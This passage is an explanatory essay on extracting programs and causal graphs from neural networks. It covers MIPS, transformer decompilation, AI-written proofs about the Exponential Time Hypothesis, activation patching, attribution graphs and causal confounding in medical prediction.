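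MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights with transformations that barely change the network's behaviour. One such network adds up the last five numbers it has read. Without the simplification, the code extracted from it gave its variables starting values such as 198, −11 and 483, and contained lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With the simplification, the extracted program just stored the last five numbers and added them.

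The next step is to turn the hidden state into discrete variables. For the addition of binary numbers, Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states and found that they formed four tight clusters. Two bits also have four possible values, so each cluster could stand for one pair of bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of matching them up, listed how the bits changed with each input, and kept the matching that gave the shortest program:

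```
next_a = b xor c xor d
next_b = (b + c + d > 1)
```

The inputs c and d are the two digits in the current column, a is the digit to write down and b is the carry. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts with the rightmost column, where 1 plus 1 gives 0, carry 1. In the next column, 1 plus 0 plus the carried 1 also gives 0, carry 1. That carry gives 1 in the last column, so the answer is 100, or 4. This is the column addition that children learn at school, and nobody had programmed it into the network.

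Trying every matching works only for small hidden states, because even four bits would give 16 clusters and about 21 trillion matchings. When the hidden state represents whole numbers instead of bits, MIPS looks for an evenly spaced grid. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which received examples and had three attempts at each task, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, and neither solved 19. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so the comparison is a poor guide to current language models. MIPS's 32 successes are more informative, but Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. In each of the 30 tasks MIPS failed, a network had therefore learned the task perfectly, but MIPS couldn't recover a working program from it.

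The failures had two main causes. In some networks the grid was slightly distorted, so a few entries in the extracted table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Michaud and colleagues note that a person could often see the right formula anyway. Other networks didn't use discrete variables. To find the most frequent number in a list, they kept something like a running balance that could take any value. It was also hard to predict from a task whether MIPS would succeed. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in any of bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4.

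Michaud and colleagues hope that methods like MIPS will discover new algorithms, since MIPS doesn't learn from human-written code. People could already program every task in their benchmark, so it didn't test whether MIPS can do this.

### Decompiling transformers

Language models are transformers rather than recurrent networks. At each position in a text, a transformer computes weighted averages of information from that position and earlier ones, then transforms the result. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into a programming language whose operations match these steps. "Select" sets the weights, "aggregate" takes the average, and an "element-wise operation" transforms the result at each position.

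Their translation is exact if one part of the transformer, which rescales its activations, can be replaced by a simpler calculation. It is also very long, because the number of lines multiplies with depth, as DeepRED's rules do. A four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then deleted every part whose removal barely changed the output, which left three lines. The shortened program gives all positions equal weight, averages them to get each character's share of the string, and outputs the character with the largest share. A one-layer model for the same task became a program of 56 lines, which was reduced to an equivalent of the three-line program.

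Another program checks strings of brackets nested up to four deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. Because the marker appears only once, dividing the other shares by its share gives the number of each kind of bracket. A closing bracket may come next if there have been more opening than closing brackets, and the string may end if the numbers are equal. A reader can check this rule in a minute, and it applies to strings of any length.

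Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program's fidelity was at least 90%. They trained the models on strings of up to about 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. At least one model could handle the longer strings on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 artificial languages. Extraction succeeded for all eight of those tasks and nine of those languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages on which no model could handle the longer strings. This fits an older conjecture that transformers can handle longer inputs when a short program exists for the task.

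Huang and colleagues don't count the six failures against their method, because those models probably contain no short program to find. That is plausible, but the method also failed on five languages where the models did handle longer strings. So when the method fails on a new model, nobody can tell whether the model contains no short program or the method didn't find it.

One response is to build models that are easier to translate. *Weights to Code* (2026) does this with a "Discrete Transformer" designed for extraction. For ordinary language models, Huang and colleagues think a simple program for the whole model is unlikely because the training data is so varied. Programs for parts of the model may still be recoverable. For example, Huang and colleagues' program for copying a string looks for an earlier occurrence of the current character and outputs the character that followed it, and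 other researchers have found the same mechanism in real language models.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some AI systems now state new knowledge in fully logical form themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but according to the hypothesis the time always grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero.

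In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs time of roughly 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)), ignoring constants in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore eventually falls below any fixed c, which makes the hypothesis false.

OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Any of the extracted formulas and programs above might not faithfully describe what happened inside the model. The proof avoids this problem because the theorem is true however the model found it, so people can use the model as an oracle without having to trust its answer.

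People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked this and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time. Szeider also calculated that, with the choices made in OpenAI's paper, the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention this threshold. Someone who knew only that the theorem was true might expect faster software. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods already used in practice.

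A person can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. Fortnow's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) gives an example from 1985. As a new graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof of a result called the switching lemma, until every step seemed right. But when Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details, Fortnow "had nothing." Understanding came only years later, when Fortnow and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of the lemma.

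Formal proofs can make the main idea harder to find, because they spell out everything. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), also by Fortnow, discusses a theorem whose central argument was fairly easy for Claude to put into Lean. The laborious part was proving that a computer can carry out a few simple operations quickly, which was so obvious that Fortnow hadn't mentioned it when explaining the proof to people. In a complete formal proof, such a fact may take up more space than the main idea.

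Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs of the refutation that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible bound. Fortnow, who hadn't verified the original, advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. Shortening a rule set usually loses some fidelity, but these weaker bounds still refute the hypothesis, because any algorithm that beats 2^(cn) for every c does so. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches. AI therefore helped researchers understand the result as well as find it.

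Understanding takes much longer than checking. The web page for Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* responds to an AI proof of a problem Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version. The proof began where Yuen's own paper had stopped, but Yuen still expected to need some time to digest it. OpenAI had released 712 mathematics papers on October 6, and when the refutation arrived three weeks later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that researchers were still struggling to digest the earlier results.

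A correct theorem is also weaker evidence than it used to be that its author understands it. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports a proposal for university hiring from a group of theoretical computer scientists. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before, for instance by asking for a blackboard talk.

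## Drawing a causal graph of a model's computation

High fidelity can't establish how a network works, as the tic-tac-toe lookup table illustrated. Interventions can come closer. In the barometer example, pinning the needle would show that it has no effect on storms. Researchers can rarely run such experiments on an economy or a living brain, but they can on a neural network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every activation in a network exactly.

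In one sense, anyone with access to a network already has its complete causal graph, with a node for every unit and an arrow for every weight, but that graph is no easier to learn from than a list of the weights. Researchers therefore look for a much smaller graph that people can read and still use to predict the effects of intervening on the network.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input and saves the activation of the part under study. The researcher then runs the network on a different input, but replaces that part's activation with the saved value before the later layers run. If the replacement changes the output, the part affects it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places the technique in a line of work that includes a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, who traced gender bias through the layers of a transformer.

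*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a numerical example of an intervention. A network takes two true-or-false values as input, and an output above zero means "true". On the input (false, true), its two middle units have activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, or "false". Setting the first unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true".

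Probes can't provide this kind of evidence. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. Patching would reveal the lack of effect, because replacing that information would leave the output unchanged. But patching one part at a time can miss a real cause. If two units carry the same information and either one is enough to produce the output, patching only one of them may not change it.

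### Testing a hypothesis about addition

Patching a part can show that it matters without showing what it represents. To test a hypothesis about what a part represents, Geiger, Lu and colleagues write it as a small causal model and match each of the model's variables to a place in the network. They then make the same change in both. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always produce matching outputs.

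One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the stored value should be 4 + 5 = 9. If a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again but replaces the activations at that location with those from the (4, 5, 6) run, the hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

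An output of 12 would support the hypothesis, but only a little. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so copying any two of them raises the total by 6. A less regular second input, such as (4, 6, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Output with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output with values from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
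| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With ten possible values for each number, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report the share of swaps that produce the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy.

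Even perfect swap accuracy doesn't prove that the network has already done the addition at that location. The location might hold x and y separately, with a later layer adding them, in which case copying both 4 and 5 would also give 12. To rule this out, a researcher has to check whether x can be swapped there without y.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran checks of this kind in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. To find where the model stored each value, they used distributed alignment search, which was introduced in *Finding Alignments*. This method rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs and rotates back. It learns the rotation that makes the effects of the swaps match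 the hypothesis as often as possible, so it can find values stored along any set of directions, not just in particular neurons.

Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added them. The hypothesis that a layer holds the total was also fully accurate in those layers, because copying all three numbers also copies their total. By layer 11, only the total could be swapped. Between layers 4 and 11, the hypothesis that a layer holds the sum of the first two numbers was more accurate than the same hypothesis for either other pair, probably because GPT-2 can use the first number but not the third when it processes the second. It was never fully accurate, so it was the best of the simple hypotheses but not correct.

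A hypothesis with a swap accuracy of 70% might be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar and colleagues suggest using different causal models for different inputs and leaving the remaining inputs unexplained. On a second task, with 64 true-or-false formulas, single hypotheses explained no more than about half of the inputs with perfect swap accuracy, while one combination of two hypotheses explained 88%. When the required accuracy dropped to 80%, every hypothesis they tried explained all the inputs, so a score of 80% on that task is very weak evidence for any particular hypothesis.

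The method can distinguish between networks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two networks on deciding whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time and partly matched a causal model of the logic behind the answers. The other was right 46% of the time and didn't match the causal model.

### Attribution graphs

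Causal abstraction can test a hypothesis, but somebody has to think of the hypothesis first. That is easy when the task is adding three numbers and much harder for a language model that can continue almost any text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presents a method from Anthropic that produces candidate explanations automatically. Each explanation is an attribution graph, which describes how a model arrived at one output for one prompt.

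The method starts by building a replacement model. This model keeps the transformer's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, but replaces the neuron layers with a larger set of sparse features, similar to an autoencoder's. These features are trained to reproduce the outputs of the original neuron layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one.

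In tests on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The researchers left out trivial prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, although it may compute that output through different steps.

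The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. An edge measures how much one node directly adds to another, and equals the first node's activation multiplied by the weight between them. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error node subtracts 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.9. A reader can see where each part of a feature's input came from, but nobody can interpret the part that came from error nodes.

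Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. They then calculate a completeness score, the share of the input to important nodes that the pruned graph still explains. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes (the default setting) scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The researchers then group similar features by hand, so the published diagrams are much simpler than the pruned graphs.

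*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" combined with "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both a two-step route and a shortcut.

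The researchers tested the two-step route by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital". They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas run with the "California" features that had become active in the Oakland run. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of experiment as inserting 4 + 5 into the addition network, with the state as the intermediate value.

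In a second example, the model added 36 and 59. The graph showed parallel paths, some tracking the approximate size of the sum and another computing its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. Ordinary column addition would instead add the last digits and carry the 1. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98 but left the tens digit intact, which supports the idea that the paths are partly separate. A researcher who had tested only the carrying hypothesis could have missed this. MIPS had found column addition in a recurrent network, so different networks may do the same task quite differently.

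Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the attribution graph method, give a subjective estimate that it provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The published cases are all successes, so readers can't tell from them how often the method misleads its users.

A graph can be wrong or incomplete in several ways. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. Features that write to many layers at once can also hide intermediate steps. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The standard version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if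 Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model reinforce each other from layer to layer, the graph leaves that out.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more systematically by suppressing features in the original model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

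Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing these graphs for models whose weights are public, so that researchers elsewhere could make and test their own. Ameisen and colleagues had found that their specially trained features did substantially better than neurons, but in January 2026 Arora and colleagues found that descriptions built from neurons could be just as sparse. If that holds generally, researchers could draw graphs from the original model's neurons and avoid the errors of a replacement model.

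### One network, thousands of explanations

Two people who study the same network carefully may still draw different graphs. For example, suppose a small network has to output 1 if exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 computes A + B. Unit 2 computes A + B − 0.5, with negative results replaced by zero. The output is 3 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2.

| A, B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
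|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One reader might set a low threshold for unit 1 and a high one for unit 2. Unit 1 then means "at least one input is 1", unit 2 means "both are", and the output is "unit 1 and not unit 2". Another reader might do the reverse, so that unit 1 means "both" and unit 2 means "at least one", and this reading also fits every row.

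We can decide between them with an intervention. If we run the network on (0, 1) but set unit 1 to 2, its value in the run on (1, 1), the output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, which is clearly on the "yes" side. The first reading predicts this "yes", because at least one input was already 1, while the second predicts "no", because "both" has changed from false to true.

Interventions can leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same task, and searched it exhaustively in two ways. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still do the task when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543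 explanations. They then took two formulas for the task and looked for places in the network where one of the formulas passed every swap test. They found 159, including some for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A reader may therefore learn much the same thing from many of the explanations. But the two formulas describe different steps, and both passed the strictest test in use.

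The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Large language models have far more units than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

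One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If a graph correctly predicts what interventions will do, an engineer can use it to control the model. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument when critics objected that swaps found by alignment search may activate pathways that are normally dormant. But this argument doesn't help someone who wants to learn which steps the model normally takes.

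Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in the experiments this still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. They see more promise in stricter tests that also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, with interventions to justify treating those parts as irrelevant.

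### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

To test a hypothesis by swapping values, a researcher must map the network's activations to the hypothesis's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this mapping can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's variables in order.

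The reason is that a sufficiently complicated mapping can make the test succeed by implementing the algorithm itself. If a layer retains the whole input, the mapping can decode the input, calculate whatever value the hypothesis requires, and choose activations that cause the later layers to give the predicted answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Anna". They tested the hypothesis that the model represents the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. Flexible mappings reached a swap accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only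 after about 3,000 steps.

The obvious remedy is to limit the allowed mappings. Distributed alignment search originally permitted only rotations, which are linear. In this experiment, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training, which is how the test should behave. But there is good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more believable. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may compute part of the answer themselves.

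Li and colleagues suggest two safeguards for answering a related question, whether a network contains a model of the world. Researchers should choose a class of simple mappings in advance and check that mappings in this class can't extract the information directly from the raw input. If they can, finding the information inside the network shows little about what the network has learned.

Testing on new kinds of cases also helps. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. The mapping had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable for their order. A hypothesis is much more credible if it passes with a simple mapping on unfamiliar cases and fails on a random network, though several hypotheses might still meet that standard.

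Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its answer on causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't refute that approach, but it means that a claim such as "this network adds the first two numbers first" is incomplete until someone specifies which mappings are allowed.

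### From the model to its subject

The arrows in these graphs describe causes inside the model. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" means that activity in the "Dallas" features raises activity in the "Texas" features. It doesn't describe a causal relation between the city and the state, and it isn't independent evidence that Dallas is in Texas. If a model were trained on text that wrongly put Dallas in Oklahoma, a graph leading to "Oklahoma City" could describe its computation just as accurately.

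Arrows in the model's graph can point the opposite way from causation in the world. A medical network might infer a disease from a patient's symptoms, so its graph would have an arrow from fever to infection, even though infections cause fevers.

A graph can still teach people about the subject if they can check what it suggests separately. The graph of Claude adding 36 + 59 suggests that people could add by estimating the sum, working out its last digit, and choosing the nearest number with that ending. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. Anyone can prove that this works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and the proof doesn't depend on whether Claude really adds that way.

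For scientists, a single node may be the most useful part of a graph. If a model that predicts disease relies on an intermediate quantity that doctors don't normally measure, they can start measuring it and see whether it predicts disease in new patients. Several graphs may fit the same network, but this matters less to researchers, who can test the hypotheses each graph suggests on patients, than to an auditor who has to certify how the network itself reaches its diagnoses.

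## Recovering causal claims about the world

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit the others. Caruana (2017) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule learner in the same study produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The pattern was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients, since a network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. They instead used logistic regression, a simpler formula whose weights people can read.

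Like the barometer rule, the asthma rule predicts well but can mislead someone who acts on it.

### Why the asthma rule misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's records look like this:

| | Share in intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 5% | 20% | 5.75% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

The last column averages over the two kinds of treatment:

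```
asthma:     0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%
no asthma:  0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 12% = 10.4%
```

Asthmatics die more often than other patients when both groups get intensive care and when neither does, even though the rule "asthma lowers risk" fits the last column. If the hospital trusted the rule and sent 1,000 asthmatics home, about 200 would die, compared with about 58 under its usual care.

A causal graph of these numbers has an arrow from asthma to death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It also has a path from asthma through intensive care to death, because asthma makes intensive care more likely and intensive care saves lives. The second path has the larger effect, so in one sense the rule is a correct causal claim. Giving a patient asthma without changing how the hospital assigns care would lower the patient's risk from 10.4% to 5.75%. But doctors choose treatments, not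 whether a patient has asthma, so they need the probability that an asthmatic dies if they intervene to send that patient home, which is 20%.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes such a model as estimating the risk "under current care". An insurer forecasting next year's deaths might want exactly that, and could use the asthma rule as it stands, provided that hospitals don't change how they treat patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the pattern as "not necessarily right or wrong".

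In 2015, researchers found the asthma pattern again with a newer kind of readable model and changed the weight for asthma by hand. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that this treats the pattern as a defect in the model, when the users had asked a causal question that the model was not designed to answer. The objection seems right, because raising the asthmatics' risk from 5.75% to, say, 15% would make the forecast wrong under current care and still not give the doctor the 20% she needs.

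Correcting weights by hand also relies on people noticing that something looks odd. The newer model showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule learner of the 1990s had missed. Many distortions would never look odd. In the invented records, the 10.4% for patients without asthma would seem plausible to a doctor, but it also depends on who got intensive care, and would rise to an equally plausible 12% if all these patients stayed at home.

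An obvious remedy is to add treatment to the model's inputs. This works for the invented hospital because only asthma affects who gets intensive care. But *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding such variables may not be enough, and real doctors also consider how ill a patient looks. Suppose that another hospital has 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases:

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths at home |
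|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mild | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| All | 162 of 900 (18%) | 116 of 1,100 (10.5%) |

Intensive care halves the death rate for both severe and mild cases, yet its patients die more often than other patients because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, and if the records don't include it, a model trained on them would make intensive care look dangerous.

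### What observational data leave open

As with fire and smoke, even complete records of every relevant variable may not show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose doctors examine 100 patients for two diseases, A and B, and find that 30 have both, 20 have only A, 10 have only B and 40 have neither. A could cause B, or B could cause A, and these counts fit both explanations equally well. If A causes B, half the patients get A, and 60% of those with A get B, as do 20% of those without A. If B causes A, 40% of patients get B, and 75% of those with B get A, as do a third of those without B.

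Both explanations produce exactly the same four groups, so examining more patients would not help. They disagree only about interventions:

| Intervention | Share with B if A causes B | Share with B if B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Cure everyone of A | 20% | 40% |
| Give everyone A | 60% | 40% |

A third explanation is that an unrecorded confounder causes both diseases and neither causes the other. Then B would stay at 40% whatever doctors did about A.

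Data on three or more variables can rule out some graphs. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are associated, but knowing A doesn't help predict C once B is known. The same is true if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both A and C, so the data can't distinguish these three graphs. If A and C both cause B and have no other connection, they are unrelated in the whole population but related among patients who have B, so the data can distinguish this graph from the other three.

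Researchers can narrow the possible causal graphs further with assumptions, for example about the mathematical form of the effects. They can also use Bayesian methods to keep several graphs and give each a probability. Neither approach adds information to the records. If two graphs would have produced identical records, training on those records gives the same network whichever graph is correct, so no extraction method can tell the graphs apart by examining the network.

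Even crude interventions add information. Recordings of skilled agents are a poor guide to how the world works because the agents' intentions affect everything they do. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) gives the example of a model for a self-driving car that might learn to accelerate because the car beside it moves, when the real reason is that the light turned green. The paper's remedy is to replace some of the skilled agents' actions with random ones while recording. On three coordination tasks, the researchers could recover the causal graph more accurately as the number of random actions increased. The model's errors when other agents were hostile fell by up to a factor of 100.

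Ghosh and colleagues found that, across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also made better predictions in unfamiliar conditions. The amount of randomness in training confounded this link by improving both the graphs and the predictions, and the link disappeared when the researchers compared only models trained with the same amount. A graph did help when agents could see only part of their surroundings or the layout changed, but using a wrong graph was worse than using none.

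### Finding the odds at which an agent switches bets

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that others can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

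Suppose nobody can directly observe the two diseases above, A and B, but an agent is very good at betting on whether a patient has B, and knows about any intervention before it bets. It wins one point for a correct "yes" or "no". A researcher who can see the agent's bets, but not its probabilities, wants to find p, the probability of B after doctors cure A. After the cure, the agent bets "no" whether p is 20% or 40%, so the researcher can't determine p from this bet alone.

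The researcher therefore offers a mixture. With probability q, doctors cure A. Otherwise, they give the patient B. The chance that the patient has B is then:

```
P(B) = q × p + (1 − q) × 1
```

When q is small, the patient almost certainly has B and the agent bets "yes". As q rises, the agent eventually switches to "no", at the point where the two bets are equally good and P(B) is 0.5. Solving for p gives:

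```
p = 1 − 0.5 / q
```

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p is 0.2, and if it switches at q = 0.833, p is 0.4. The researcher then needs the probability of B after doctors give a patient A. If the agent bets "no" here, the same mixture works. If it bets "yes", mixing in patients who certainly have B would never change its bet, so the researcher mixes in patients whom doctors have cured of B instead. The chance of B is then q × p, and a switch at q = 0.833 means that p is 0.6. If the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, A causes B. If both are 0.4, A doesn't cause B, and similar bets about A will show whether B causes A.

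Richens and Everitt extend this to any number of variables by starting with those that directly affect the payoff and working back to their causes. They also prove the converse, that someone with the causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes. Learning the causal model and learning to cope with the changes are therefore equivalent in terms of information. It is surprising that the agent's decisions contain so much information, because they are the only variable the researcher observes.

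Real agents make mistakes, so the proof allows for regret, the amount by which an agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Suppose the betting agent may choose either bet whenever their expected payoffs differ by at most 0.1 points. If p is really 0.2, the agent might switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, and the researcher's estimate would lie between 0.11 and 0.27. If p were 0.4, the estimate would lie between 0.33 and 0.45. These ranges don't overlap, so the researcher can still tell the two cases apart. With a regret of 0.2, the ranges become 0 to 0.33 and 0.25 to 0.5, so an estimate of 0.3 would fit either value of p. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Regret can also cause the recovered graph to miss weak arrows, but not to include false ones.

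The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, on every variable in the environment that matters to its payoff.
- The researcher must know what the variables are and what the agent is trying to achieve.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The decision must not itself affect the variables that determine the payoff, which excludes most robotics and game playing.

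A few finely balanced environments are exceptions. For example, if a variable changes the spread of payoffs but not their average, an agent that maximises its average payoff never needs to know about it. Richens and Everitt expect that the condition on decisions can be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes such a result.

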